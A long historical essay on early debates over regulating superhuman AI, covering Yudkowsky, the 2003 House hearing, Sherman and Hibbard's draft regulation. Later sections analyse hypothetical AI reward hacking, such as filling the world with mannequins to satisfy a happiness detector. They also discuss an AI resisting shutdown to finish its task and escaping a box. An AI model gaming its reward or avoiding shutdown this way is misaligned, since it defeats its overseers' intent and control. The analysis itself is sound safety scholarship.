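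Yudkowsky's argument gives reasons for Vinge's premise that no law can bind everyone. Those reasons are stronger against a ban by a few countries than against one backed by inspections, which he did not examine. His lone hacker scenario also depends on manufacturers continuing to make faster chips and sell them to everybody. He equated halting that progress with abandoning computing altogether, and did not discuss narrower controls, such as limits on the largest machines.

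Yudkowsky spent as much effort explaining why people wanted relinquishment as arguing that it would fail. He thought that people who hear of a threat need to do something, but also want to look away from any risk they cannot remove, and that Joy's proposal satisfied both needs. He may be right, but a policy can be workable even if the people recommending it are frightened.

Yudkowsky's more useful point was that a failed campaign for relinquishment would do harm. If it merely made the public hostile to AI, it would be harder to teach developers about friendliness. If it won a ban in only some countries, it would drive research out of public view and give the lead to people less likely to care about safety. He thought supporters of relinquishment would not notice these effects because they were not planning for failure. Many years later, he came to support an international ban himself.

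### Selective support

Selective support, the policy marked with a plus sign, means choosing the technology you like and speeding it up. Yudkowsky wrote that this is almost always the best way to influence which technologies arrive first. He argued that regulation and relinquishment do nothing until their supporters have enough power to pass a law, while selective support brings some benefit from the first supporter onwards. The argument suited SIAI, a small institute with no political influence. It was already acting on the argument by running its own project and trying to persuade other developers to adopt its ideas.

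He had planned some of the persuasion in detail. SIAI hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist", who would see all of its research on friendliness but take no part in building its AI. The evangelist could therefore sign confidentiality agreements with rival companies and advise them. He thought companies that seriously expected to reach superhuman AI should install each structural safeguard one step before the AI needed it, and include the 10 per cent of the moral content that does 90 per cent of the work. SIAI would aim much higher, because it had no customers to satisfy.

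Yudkowsky also wanted any project in the middle of a hard takeoff to call the evangelist. The evangelist was to tell no one else, not even Yudkowsky, who feared a worldwide panic. Under this plan, the most important event in history might take place without any government knowing. That is a major policy decision, but it was made in a passage about safety procedures.

In 2001 all this was still mostly a plan. Yudkowsky was SIAI's only available expert on friendliness, and he could not sign confidentiality agreements because he expected to lead its own AI project. In an April 2001 mailing-list message, he wrote that work on Flare, SIAI's planned programming language, could not begin until there was at least one full-time person to run it.

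He listed no drawbacks to selective support, but spreading ideas about building a self-improving AI obviously also helps developers who ignore the parts about safety. He also held the three policies to different standards. Regulation had to guarantee a Friendly AI, and relinquishment had to stop every developer on Earth, but selective support only had to do some good. By that last standard, a legal requirement for an improvements counter would also count in regulation's favor.

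### How the premises held up

Yudkowsky gave little evidence that the leading projects would be the ones most concerned with safety. He wrote that he expected "and hope[d]" that the projects closest to a hard takeoff would be aiming for one, and that such projects would tend to know about friendliness. One of his own examples suggests otherwise. Douglas Lenat was the sort of person the argument against regulation relied on, a gifted researcher with a new kind of system. His program Eurisko could revise its own rules of thumb, and Yudkowsky thought Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk of a hard takeoff when he first switched it on. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had regarded it as a risk. He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists wrote a paper to check that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

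In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard attacked this premise and objected that Yudkowsky had neglected the political process. In his reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Yudkowsky was worried about developers who did not understand what they were doing. He wrote that with enough computing power they might produce an AI by brute force, but that nobody could produce friendliness that way.

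Later history gives the premise some support. Founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers of the 2020s, spoke publicly about the dangers of advanced AI before or when they started their companies. But people can be aware of a danger without knowing how to remove it. All three companies also sell products, and Yudkowsky had expected commercial projects to have less freedom to spend time on safety. He wrote that a commercial project surprised by a hard takeoff would have a lot of work to do before it was even nominally ready.

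The claim that friendliness would take little extra work was an untested prediction from his own theory. He said that friendliness might take more understanding than AI itself, and that only the programming would be quick. But a competitor who skips friendliness avoids both the programming and the work of understanding it. By 2003 he was calling the book "confessedly incomplete" and saying that it was very hard to find a model of Friendly AI that works. He also said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. This makes regulation look hopeless, but it is almost as discouraging for anyone trying to promote Friendly AI by teaching other companies.

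Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose praise for the 2001 book appears at its front, was also doubtful by 2012. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee friendliness in an advanced AI, and looked for ways to make it more probable. Developers now produce their most capable systems by training, in which an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the program performs well. Yudkowsky had planned to write down an AI's goals, but nobody writes down the goals that training produces. Training is not evolution, but it is more like the trial-and-error methods he made an exception for than the design his estimate covered.

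Yudkowsky's argument from computing power has a mixed record, and SIAI moved away from it. In 2010 he and his colleagues wrote that they suspected AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight, rather than a hardware problem that Moore's law would solve. If they were right, faster chips do not steadily make it easier for a lone hacker to build AI, and delay does less harm than he had claimed in 2001. Developments in the 2020s partly support the older view, since computing power turned out to matter enormously. But the leading systems need data centres that cost billions, which a lone hacker could not hide.

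The 2010 statement makes a shorter and milder case against prohibition than the Institute made in 2001. After mentioning Joy's call for restrictions, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the benefits of AI and the competitive advantages it offers would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce ("very difficult" in the web version). In 2001 Yudkowsky had called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility". The statement does not discuss Asimov's laws, courts or the psychology of Joy's supporters, and it presents Friendly AI as SIAI's "primary approach" to reducing the risk. It also recommends research on international cooperation and on how to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

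## The 2003 hearing and a clause on superhuman AI in United States law

Yudkowsky had worried about what Congress would do if it tried to make AI safe. Two years later, on 9 April 2003, the House Committee on Science held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology, and one member used his five minutes to ask when people would create an intelligence greater than their own. By the end of the year, a federal nanotechnology statute mentioned artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity".

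### The witnesses

The House Committee on Science was considering H.R. 766, a bill to give federal nanotechnology research a permanent structure. It published the hearing transcript and a briefing paper in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). The briefing paper cites Joy's *Wired* article and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* as sources of public concern, but notes that many experts considered Joy's predictions science fiction.

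Four people testified:

- Ray Kurzweil predicted that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s and repeated his case against giving up whole fields of research.
- Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, wanted more research on whether tiny particles harm people and the environment.
- Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, wanted panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as courts choose juries, to question experts and advise the government.
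- Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, wanted unbiased physicists to review whether molecular manufacturing, which means building large objects with every atom in a planned position, is feasible.

Winner and Peterson disagreed about inevitability, the premise that Vinge and Joy's critics had relied on. Peterson said that developing advanced nanotechnology was not optional, because many countries and companies were already working toward it. Winner called talk of inevitability a "clever ploy" by promoters, since nobody asks the public for an opinion about something that will happen anyway. He argued that a new technology needs a broad coalition of people willing to accept it, citing nuclear power and genetically modified food, the same examples Brown and Duguid had used. This is true of products that people must buy or live next to, but an army or laboratory that builds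 a superintelligence for its own use does not need such a coalition.

Peterson also had a more careful argument against delay. A project to develop molecular manufacturing in 2003 would have to be large, so other countries could easily watch it. As laboratories everywhere improved, smaller and better-hidden projects would become possible. She therefore recommended a fast, well-funded international project with arms-control verification, and reported estimates that it would take ten to fifteen years. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly about faster computers, but concluded that his own institute should hurry.

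Kurzweil offered computer viruses as evidence that people can control things that copy themselves. He said programmers had kept viruses to a nuisance, even though the industry was unregulated and its practitioners unlicensed. Winner objected that viruses stay inside computer systems, while the products of nanotechnology would enter human bodies and the natural environment. Kurzweil answered that nobody was proposing to release self-copying machines into nature. The comparison is even weaker for superintelligence, because antivirus programmers succeed by being about as clever as the people who write viruses, and a superintelligence would be much cleverer than they are.

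### Sherman's question

Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" because it had given people nuclear fusion. He noted that the need to stop nuclear weapons from spreading arose less than a decade after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear explosions. He then imagined a Neanderthal meeting a Cro-Magnon and wondered whether the next intelligence would be humanity's offspring, its competitor or a bit of both.

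After his time ran out, Sherman asked each witness how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than that of any known human. He told them to pick a number too far off for anyone to hold them to it, because "we will forget your answer in less than a decade".

| Witness | Answer | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 26 years | 2029 |
| Colvin | 45 years | 2048 |
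| Winner | "I hope never" | none |
| Peterson | 25 to 30 years | 2028 to 2033 |

These answers deserve little weight as forecasts. Sherman had asked the witnesses to "shout out" a number, and his question covered genetic engineering as well as machines. Colvin said later in the hearing that such possibilities were too distant for anyone to study accurately. Peterson was surprised that the question had come up. She said that people often dismissed her work as science fiction, but that a forecast for thirty years ahead that doesn't sound like science fiction is certainly wrong.

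Winner was the only witness who treated the matter as something to decide rather than predict. He asked why the government should spend public money on producing a race of "post-humans", and thought most people would be deeply distressed to learn of the idea. Kurzweil replied that people with Parkinson's disease already had computers in their brains, and that these technologies would improve the human species, not replace it. In a second round of questions, Winner said that almost none of the world's six billion people were involved in such projects, and that the rest might want a say.

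Nobody in the discussion asked how to give a superhuman mind good goals or how to keep control of it. Sherman had compared AI to nuclear weapons, but his time ran out before anyone could discuss what non-proliferation would mean for a computer program.

### Kurzweil on debate and regulation

At the hearing, Kurzweil said he was disturbed that Zambia and Zimbabwe had refused food aid because of European campaigns against genetically modified crops. To avoid similar reactions to nanotechnology, he wanted well-funded public forums and reviews by people from many disciplines, "not bureaucracy and regulation, but open dialogue and exploration".

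His main example of harmful regulation was biological defence. A terrorist who engineers a virus does not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the scientists developing a treatment do, and he said that they could not wait eight years for it. This is Vinge's complaint about laws that restrain only those who obey them, applied to safety research. David Wu, a Democrat from Oregon, replied that the FDA had approved some very effective cancer drugs in months at most. He also said that the treaty against nuclear testing banned a kind of experiment, that many nations had accepted it, and that drawing such lines was Congress's job.

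Kurzweil called Wu's comments "well taken" and qualified his own in his closing remarks. He listed work he would rather not see funded or published, such as altering common cold and flu viruses to make them destructive, and said particularly dangerous things did need regulation. He had argued for the same fine-grained relinquishment in his reply to Joy, and again he named no limit for AI. After the hearing, Hibbard, by contrast, defended regulating AI.

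### How superhuman AI got into the bill

When Boehlert and his cosponsors introduced H.R. 766 in February, it required research on "societal and ethical concerns" but did not name any. The House Committee on Science amended the bill on 1 May. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003), Sherman sponsored the amendment on "nonhuman intelligence". The amended text appears in *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the report the committee sent to the full House five days later.

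The House passed its bill on 7 May. In November both chambers passed a negotiated Senate version, which President Bush signed on 3 December as the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The final wording is in section 7501(b)(10) of title 15 of the United States Code, *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018).

| | February bill | Committee's version, May | Law, December |
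|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence among the concerns** | Not mentioned | "human performance enhancement" and "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" | Use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop AI "which exceeds human capacity" |
| **Research on social concerns** | Required | Required | Required |
| **Work on these concerns at the new research centres** | Not required | Required | Required |
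| **Regular public discussions** | Not required | Not required | Required |
| **Separate study that includes AI** | Not required | Within six years | With the first outside review |

Sherman therefore brought the subject into the bill, but the law does not use the committee's phrase, and he may not have written the final wording. The committee's phrase, "nonhuman intelligence", could include a machine as clever as a dog or an animal that biologists had altered. The law's wording is narrower and refers specifically to AI that surpasses people.

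Another part of the law closely follows Winner's testimony. He had asked Congress to put citizens' panels in the bill and said they were also called consensus conferences, and the law includes both terms as examples of how to hold the public discussions. Peterson got less of what she wanted. The committee's version required a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, how soon it might come and what research it would need. The law instead requires a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without the tiny robotic arms that Peterson had described to the committee.

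### What the law required

The clause applies to the federal nanotechnology programme. It has to make sure that people consider a list of ethical, legal, environmental and social concerns, including superhuman AI, while they develop nanotechnology. It must do so in four ways:

1. set up a research programme to identify the concerns, and publish the results widely;
2. require the nanotechnology research centres that it funds to work on social, ethical and environmental concerns;
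3. combine this research with the technical research "insofar as possible";
4. hold regular public discussions and take account of what people say.

A separate section, 7504(c), required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to conduct a single study of whether the responsible development of nanotechnology needed "standards, guidelines, or strategies". Congress listed six topics, the last of which was the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The list also included self-copying machines, their release into nature, and encryption, all of which are covered in the Foresight Institute's guidelines that Peterson had recommended to the committee. The Council's first review was due by 10 June 2005.

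An agency could comply with the clause by holding a discussion and publishing a paper. Congress placed no duty on AI developers unless they ran one of the nanotechnology centres. It did not ban or license anything, require a safety test, or let any official stop a project. It also did not define "human capacity", but this hardly mattered because no penalty or permission depended on the term.

The clause also had an odd scope. It covered AI only where nanotechnology helped to develop it, so it excluded a superintelligence that resulted from a better program. But Kurzweil had told the committee that some definitions of nanotechnology include anything with key features smaller than 100 nanometres, and that ordinary electronics had already reached that size. By that definition, almost any advanced computer would count as nanotechnology. Congress dealt with the Defense Department's nanotechnology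 budget in a different bill, although the department was the second-largest spender. The military race that Vinge had imagined was therefore mostly outside the programme.

Congress also set aside no fixed amount of money for studying the social, ethical and environmental effects of nanotechnology. Colvin had guessed that less than 1 per cent of the nearly $1 billion planned for nanotechnology that year, or under $10 million, would go to this research. She suggested 3 to 5 per cent, as the Department of Energy had done in the Human Genome Project, and Kurzweil agreed. At the committee's meeting on 1 May, Sherman proposed 5 per cent, which would have been about $118 million of the $2.36 billion that the committee's bill authorised over three years. The committee was willing to name nonhuman intelligence in the bill, which cost nothing, but Semiconductor Digest reported that it voted down Sherman's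 proposal after a spirited argument about fixing the amount in advance.

The money mattered because agencies had neglected this kind of research before. In 2001 the National Science Foundation had invited proposals on the social effects of nanotechnology, but it received few and funded none. A review panel of the National Academy of Sciences blamed the competition's design. Social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers for the same grants, and none sat on the judging committees. The new law gave the subject more standing by requiring the funded centres to address it. But the programme's annual report only has to give the total spent on all the listed concerns, so Congress cannot tell from that figure whether any of the money went to AI.

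In January 2017, Congress changed the statute's outside reviews from every three years to every four and left its words about superhuman AI unchanged.

Legislators who knew little about AI ordered research and public discussion, not the "unbreakable" design rules that Yudkowsky had expected from Congress. Those measures would not have stopped anyone from working on Friendly AI and might even have funded some of that work. One clause in a law about another technology is weak evidence of how Congress would have treated AI itself, but it does show that in 2003 a single interested member could get superhuman AI into a bill within a month of raising it at a hearing.

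### Sherman's proposals about "ambition"

Sherman returned to the subject in *Engineered Intelligence* (2007), a speech to a healthcare technology conference that he later updated. He called the creation of superhuman minds a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. He expected a feedback loop much like Good's intelligence explosion, and doubted that such a machine could be kept in a box, because somebody would give it hands "in return for a good stock tip".

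He misremembered the hearing, though. He told his audience the experts had agreed that in roughly 25 years a computer would exceed human intelligence and pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in a written conversation that it is human. Only Kurzweil and Peterson had given answers near 25 years, and his question had not mentioned the test.

Sherman found some comfort in a distinction between intelligence and ambition. He defined ambition as an instinct to survive, a desire to change one's surroundings in order to survive, and usually a desire to multiply. He said his washing machine did not seem to care whether he switched it off, but his pet mouse did. Like Yudkowsky, he traced these drives to evolution and thought a computer need not have them. He had therefore urged the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded advanced computing research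 for the military, to develop systems that were as useful as possible but had no self-awareness, or at least no ambition.

But a machine might protect itself without any instinct for survival. If its task is to cure a disease, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then finish the task. Removing ambition would then mean giving a machine goals without giving it that reason, which is a difficult technical problem. Sherman did not say how DARPA's engineers should solve it or how an official could check that they had.

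Sherman's other proposal was a pause. He expected the benefits of computing and genetics to arrive gradually and long before the dangers, unlike nuclear technology, which the world first encountered as a bomb. He argued that, with planning, people could enjoy powerful computers without creating new levels of intelligence, and then stop to decide whether they wanted "a new intelligent species or two". This is milder than Joy's relinquishment, because research could continue up to a limit and people could later vote to cross it. But it depends on a soft takeoff and on someone recognising the limit in time. It also requires every country to stop at the limit, and Sherman, who had chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear non-proliferation, proposed no treaty to bind them to it.

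Sherman was still using the same vocabulary nearly two decades later. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) proposed a statement that the government should work with leading AI companies on research to control whether their systems develop self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation or goals of their own. The statement was drafted as a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding expression of opinion. Sherman also tried, in a companion amendment, to add signs of self-awareness and ambition to a legal definition.

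## Hibbard's draft regulation of 2003 and the dispute over it

Members of SL4 discussed Sherman's hearing, and Bill Hibbard noticed that they saw regulation as interference with their research. On 9 May 2003, a month after the hearing, he posted his critique of SIAI's guidelines to SL4 and to a second mailing list for AI researchers. Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin-Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center. *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015) credits him with a doctorate in computer science, three open-source programs for visualising data and a book called *Super-Intelligent Machines*. Yudkowsky had said that he had never heard anyone propose a specific regulation. Within three weeks of Hibbard's post, the argument had led to a draft law with numbers in it.

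### Who would choose the values

Hibbard expected individual researchers to have the ideas that make AI possible, and he thought many of them would want it to serve everyone. But he expected them to lose control of their ideas by publishing them, selling them or working for a wealthy organisation. Otherwise, a government would seize the research and forbid them to publish, as he said the American government had done with cryptography in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Their owners would choose the goals, so a corporation's AI would pursue profit and a government's AI would pursue political and military power.

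Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement could force the owners to protect everybody else. The movement would need an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, much as governments already do for cars, household chemicals and pollution. He was right about the cost of the machines. He also predicted that the dangerous AIs would be those that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people, much as today's chatbots seem to do.

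Hibbard also objected on technical grounds that SIAI's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, and that they left programmers to decide what a young AI should value until it could work out what friendliness means. He expected rich organisations to fill these gaps to suit themselves.

Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that Hibbard was worried about the wrong people, because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world and the danger is that somebody will do it by accident. He also argued that there was "nothing to fight over", since anyone who can give an AI whatever values they like can also give it values that represent humanity fairly, and anyone who lacks that skill will get an AI that does something they did not intend. In his view, a company that fights to have AI serve its shareholders is therefore only fighting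 over "who gets to commit suicide".

This argument shows that a skilled builder could be fair, but not that the builder would be. Yudkowsky was guessing about character when he found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean". He also assumed that the person with the skill chooses the goal, whereas Hibbard argued that an employer usually does.

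### The six assumptions

Yudkowsky listed six assumptions about AI that he thought Hibbard's politics depended on, and rejected all of them. Hibbard (2003) went through the list the next day under the same subject line.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He had never said "short-term". An intelligent machine understands the long-term effects of what it does. |
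| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power depends on algorithms too, but nobody will keep the essential ones secret from powerful organisations. |
| There is no rapid self-improvement, hard takeoff or "first" AI, and everyone's AI improves at about the same rate. | He did not know where this came from. His book discusses how AIs evolve and how to train young ones. |
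| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and AI morality is an easy problem. | He had never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | People expect them to do this for nuclear power. He did not claim that it would be simple for AI. |
| Officials can understand the choices that matter, and the conflict of interest over them matters more than the builders' greater competence. | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and an AI built for military victory may kill many people. |

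Hibbard's case for regulation depends on the last two assumptions. If inspectors cannot judge a design, or if all the designs in dispute are equally fatal, an agency can do nothing useful. His nuclear comparison supports his case less than he thought, because engineers knew how a safe reactor works before inspectors had to check one.

Yudkowsky made one concession that narrowed his disagreement with Hibbard. He was concerned about AIs capable of a hard takeoff. If a powerful organisation owned a program that had large social effects but could not rapidly improve itself, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

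### Goertzel's diagnosis and Hibbard's three choices

Ben Goertzel, who was running an AI project called Novamente, thought the dispute was mainly about takeoff speed. He wrote in a comment of 23 May, which Hibbard quoted, that SIAI's arguments were more relevant to a hard takeoff, while Hibbard was exploring safeguards that only a soft takeoff would allow, such as regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

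Hibbard partly agreed. He expected intelligence to rise sharply eventually, but only years or decades after the first intelligent machines, which might themselves be decades away. He had two reasons. First, AI researchers had made no real progress on connecting words to experience, and he believed that a machine could not reason intelligently about horses until it had seen, heard, smelled and touched them. Second, even a clever machine with that experience would need a long time to acquire good judgement, as people do. The claim about horses now looks wrong, since language models reason about many things they know mainly from text. His guess of decades has held up better. He concluded from it that regulating AI research in 2003 would do more harm than good.

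On 26 May, Hibbard set out three choices: prohibit AI, as Joy wanted; leave it unregulated, as SIAI wanted; or regulate it. He thought prohibition was impossible because people would want the benefits and outlaws would build AI anyway. He thought leaving AI unregulated was politically impossible because frightened voters would demand action once machines began to surprise them. He also put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1.0. He based that figure on his belief that wealthy institutions would have motives to compromise on safety, not on a calculation.

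He also answered Vinge's complaint that a law only ensures that whoever breaks it gets the technology. An illegal project has to hide its computers, staff and network traffic, which slows it down. A legal project could get government money, and he noted that the US defence budget was $400 billion a year. This is a reasonable answer for gangs and small companies but not for a hostile state. Hibbard called that problem "disturbing" and hoped that the number of non-democracies would keep falling.

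Hibbard considered a ban unenforceable but trusted the police to enforce regulations. These positions are compatible because a ban has to stop every outlaw forever, while his regulations only had to hold outlaws back long enough for a legal project to finish first. After that, he expected safe AIs to take over enforcement.

### The draft regulation

The same day, Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no advocate of AI regulation had yet met. He asked Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe Singularity more likely if the government tried to enforce it. Hibbard replied on 29 May, warning that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation, security or law enforcement, and that professionals would have to improve his ideas.

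Hibbard's rule applied to any machine that learns and can perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second. The machine's only initial reinforcement value would have to be "human happiness". In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring a reward. Its reinforcement value determines what counts as a reward. Experts in human behaviour would train a detector to measure happiness from facial expressions, voices and body language.

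Hibbard guessed that *N* might be about 10¹⁵. He wanted it high enough to exclude ordinary uses such as weather prediction, and low enough to include any intelligence much greater than a human's. Harmless learning programs that needed more power could get individual exemptions, and inspections would check how their owners used them. Courts would settle disputes after hearing expert witnesses.

Hibbard linked to a photograph of the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, as an example of the kind of facility where machine intelligence would probably first appear. It was then the fastest computer in the world and could do 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, but *N* was 25 times higher. The rule would therefore have restricted nobody in 2003, which fits his view that it was too early to regulate. But he included no procedure for raising *N*, and a single leading AI chip of the 2020s can do about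 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly equal to *N*.

The definition of learning was also too broad. Hibbard said a system learns if its responses to inputs change over time, which is true of an airline's booking system. Yet the rule left a loophole, since a developer could train an AI on a large, regulated machine, stop its learning and run copies on smaller machines that the rule did not cover.

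### How he would enforce it

Hibbard described two versions of the regulation. In the strict one, only a government project could develop learning machines above the limit, apart from the exempted uses. The project, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, could employ people from private companies and pursue several competing designs. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the inspection of each design. The project's huge budget would attract talented designers who might otherwise join an outlaw project.

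The looser version would keep the government project but also license private ones. Inspectors would work inside the design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that a design followed the rule. Hibbard answered the complaint that officials would not understand the designs by putting the burden of proof on designers. An inspector who could not follow an explanation could refuse to approve the design.

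Hibbard wanted to monitor computers and experts to catch outlaws. Anyone could buy chips, but only a few factories made them, so a government could control what went into them. Computer companies already planned to build security hardware into personal computers, which Hibbard opposed because he expected it to enforce copyright. He proposed putting something similar on every chip faster than *N*/*M*, where *M* was 1,000 or 10,000. If someone linked enough of these chips to work on one tightly connected problem, the chips would stop unless they had an inspection certificate. A government could also ban open sales of such chips and reserve them for inspected computer centres. He thought a limit of 10¹² operations per second would be plenty for home users.

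He did not spell out the trade-off in choosing *M*. With *M* at 1,000, a chip can do up to 10¹² operations per second without a lock, and an outlaw needs 1,000 such chips to reach 10¹⁵. Raising *M* to 10,000 means the outlaw needs 10,000 chips, which are harder to hide, but it also extends the locks to every chip faster than 10¹¹ operations per second.

An outlaw project would also be vulnerable through its experts. Many people would know something about it, and Hibbard expected them to take bribes, quarrel and turn each other in, as long as the police were neither lazy nor corrupt. International treaties would prohibit the military use of learning machines above the limit and set up bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate regulation and inspection. He did not say what would happen to a country that refused to sign.

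He then listed three "wild cards" that could upset the scheme:

- A new technology such as quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million build a machine that does 10³⁰ operations per second.
- Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second. That is a ten-thousandth of *N*, and a single unlocked chip could supply it.
- Saddam Hussein might use his truckloads of $100 bills to buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

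The arithmetic in the joke about Saddam is correct. Sony rated the console's processor at about 6 billion operations per second, so a million consoles could in principle do 6 × 10¹⁵ per second, six times the limit, without any chip fast enough to need a lock. Hibbard answered that no plan covers every contingency and that any strategy has to adapt. This is fair, but the Novamente case is a more basic problem than the other two. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that intelligence needs, the government has to keep lowering *N* until it regulates everybody's computer.

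### The mannequins

Yudkowsky replied about an hour and a half later. In the passages that Hibbard quoted, he attacked the required value rather than the limit, the licences or the chips. He argued that an AI designed to value happy faces could drug everyone into bliss, or fill the world with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" whose faces satisfied the detector. The AI would appear to work well while it was too weak to replace people, so nobody would be warned.

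A hypothetical scoring rule shows why the AI might make mannequins. Suppose it gets one point for every happy face the detector finds. Making all of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003 happy would give it six billion points. A quintillion (10¹⁸) mannequins would give it more than a hundred million times as many, if the detector accepts them. Scoring the average instead of the total would not help, because mannequins, unlike people, never frown.

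Durant Schoon had made a similar objection two weeks earlier (Schoon 2003). He worried that an AI that followed the letter of such a rule without understanding its purpose would send out tiny robots to keep people drugged. Hibbard had answered that drugs bring only short-term happiness, and that an intelligent AI would learn this. He now gave Yudkowsky a longer version of that answer, arguing that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world, and that its model would connect happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He said that babies love their mothers at first for warmth and milk, and that this simple attachment grows into something much richer. He also said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

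Hibbard's reply works only if the reward is happiness itself, but in his draft the reward was whatever the detector reported. An AI with an accurate model of the world would predict that mannequins will keep setting off the detector for millions of years, so the further ahead it plans, the more reason it has to build them.

Hibbard had a better point about vagueness. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's objection applies to any goal defined by things a machine can observe. SIAI avoided the problem by leaving its goal undefined, which gives a dishonest builder a loophole, because an inspector can check for a happiness detector but not whether an AI is "good". Since Hibbard's draft defined its goal by observable things, it was easier to enforce than SIAI's guidelines but also easier for a machine to satisfy in the wrong way.

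### The second round in 2006

The two men resumed the argument three years later, when Yudkowsky, in a draft book chapter, used a proposal that Hibbard had published in 2001 as an example of failure. Yudkowsky asked whether an AI built that way would cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that this assumed a stupid implementation. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he objected more sharply that the AI in this scenario has to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a drawing from a face.

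Yudkowsky (2006) answered that being able to tell two things apart is different from putting them in the category that somebody wants. A detector trained on three pictures of smiles and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car could learn to look for smiling people, or for anything in the shape of a smile. Either rule gets all fifteen pictures right. But on eighteen new objects that include two smiling people and three molecular smiley faces, the first rule accepts two objects and the second accepts five. A superintelligence can easily see that a smiley face is not a person, but if its training gave it the broader category, it has no reason to care about the difference. More computing power does not help, because the missing information is about what the trainers wanted.

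The trainers could correct the detector by showing it smiley faces and marking them wrong. But Yudkowsky pointed out that a young AI cannot fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so its trainers never see it make that mistake. Once it is powerful enough to do so, their frowns have little effect on it.

Hibbard replied that people agree almost unanimously about what a human being is, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to agree with them if its reward for learning categories was agreement with humans. By adding that condition, he assumed most of what he had to prove. In a design he had published in 2004, the AI would keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognised would approve or reject its judgements. But if the AI ever accepted a mannequin as a person, it could count the mannequin among those approving its judgements, including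 judgements that other mannequins were people.

The same gap undermines some safeguards he suggested in 2006, such as counting each dead person as extremely unhappy. If an AI counts a quintillion mannequins as people, killing six billion people barely changes the total when each death subtracts one point.

Robin Lee Powell, another list member, also argued that even a perfect measure of happiness might be the wrong goal, because an AI could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that nobody would call that long-term life satisfaction. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the AI would be built only to make them happy. Hibbard thought the AI would take what people say into account, because it is part of how they express their feelings. He wanted the public's consent to the law, but his design for the AI that the law required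 did not treat consent separately from happiness. A machine that treats a refusal as a sign of unhappiness might try to cheer the person up instead of stopping.

Machine-learning researchers now call this kind of failure reward hacking, and they often see trained systems earn high scores in ways their designers did not want. Hibbard was right that capable machines can learn human categories very well, but learning these categories does not make the machines adopt them as goals.

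### What the objection leaves standing

A law can therefore be enforceable and still require a dangerous design. Hibbard answered, at least in outline, the half of Yudkowsky's challenge that asked for enforceable detail, but he did not show that enforcing the rule would make a safe Singularity more likely.

In 2006 Hibbard repudiated the fixed detector of his 2001 paper and wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from it. The detector in his 2003 draft was much the same. If Congress had passed the draft, a builder who used Hibbard's improved design of 2004 might have broken the law. Yudkowsky had feared this kind of outcome in 2001, when he opposed making any theory official. By 2006, he could not think of a positive proposal in his own 2001 book that he still considered correct, except perhaps for a piece of standard mathematics.

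The mannequin example most weakens the case for the required value and for the provisions meant to enforce it. Inspectors would have approved or rejected designs according to whether they had the detector. The strict version looks worst, since it would have given the government a monopoly, an enormous budget and a legal duty to build the flawed machine.

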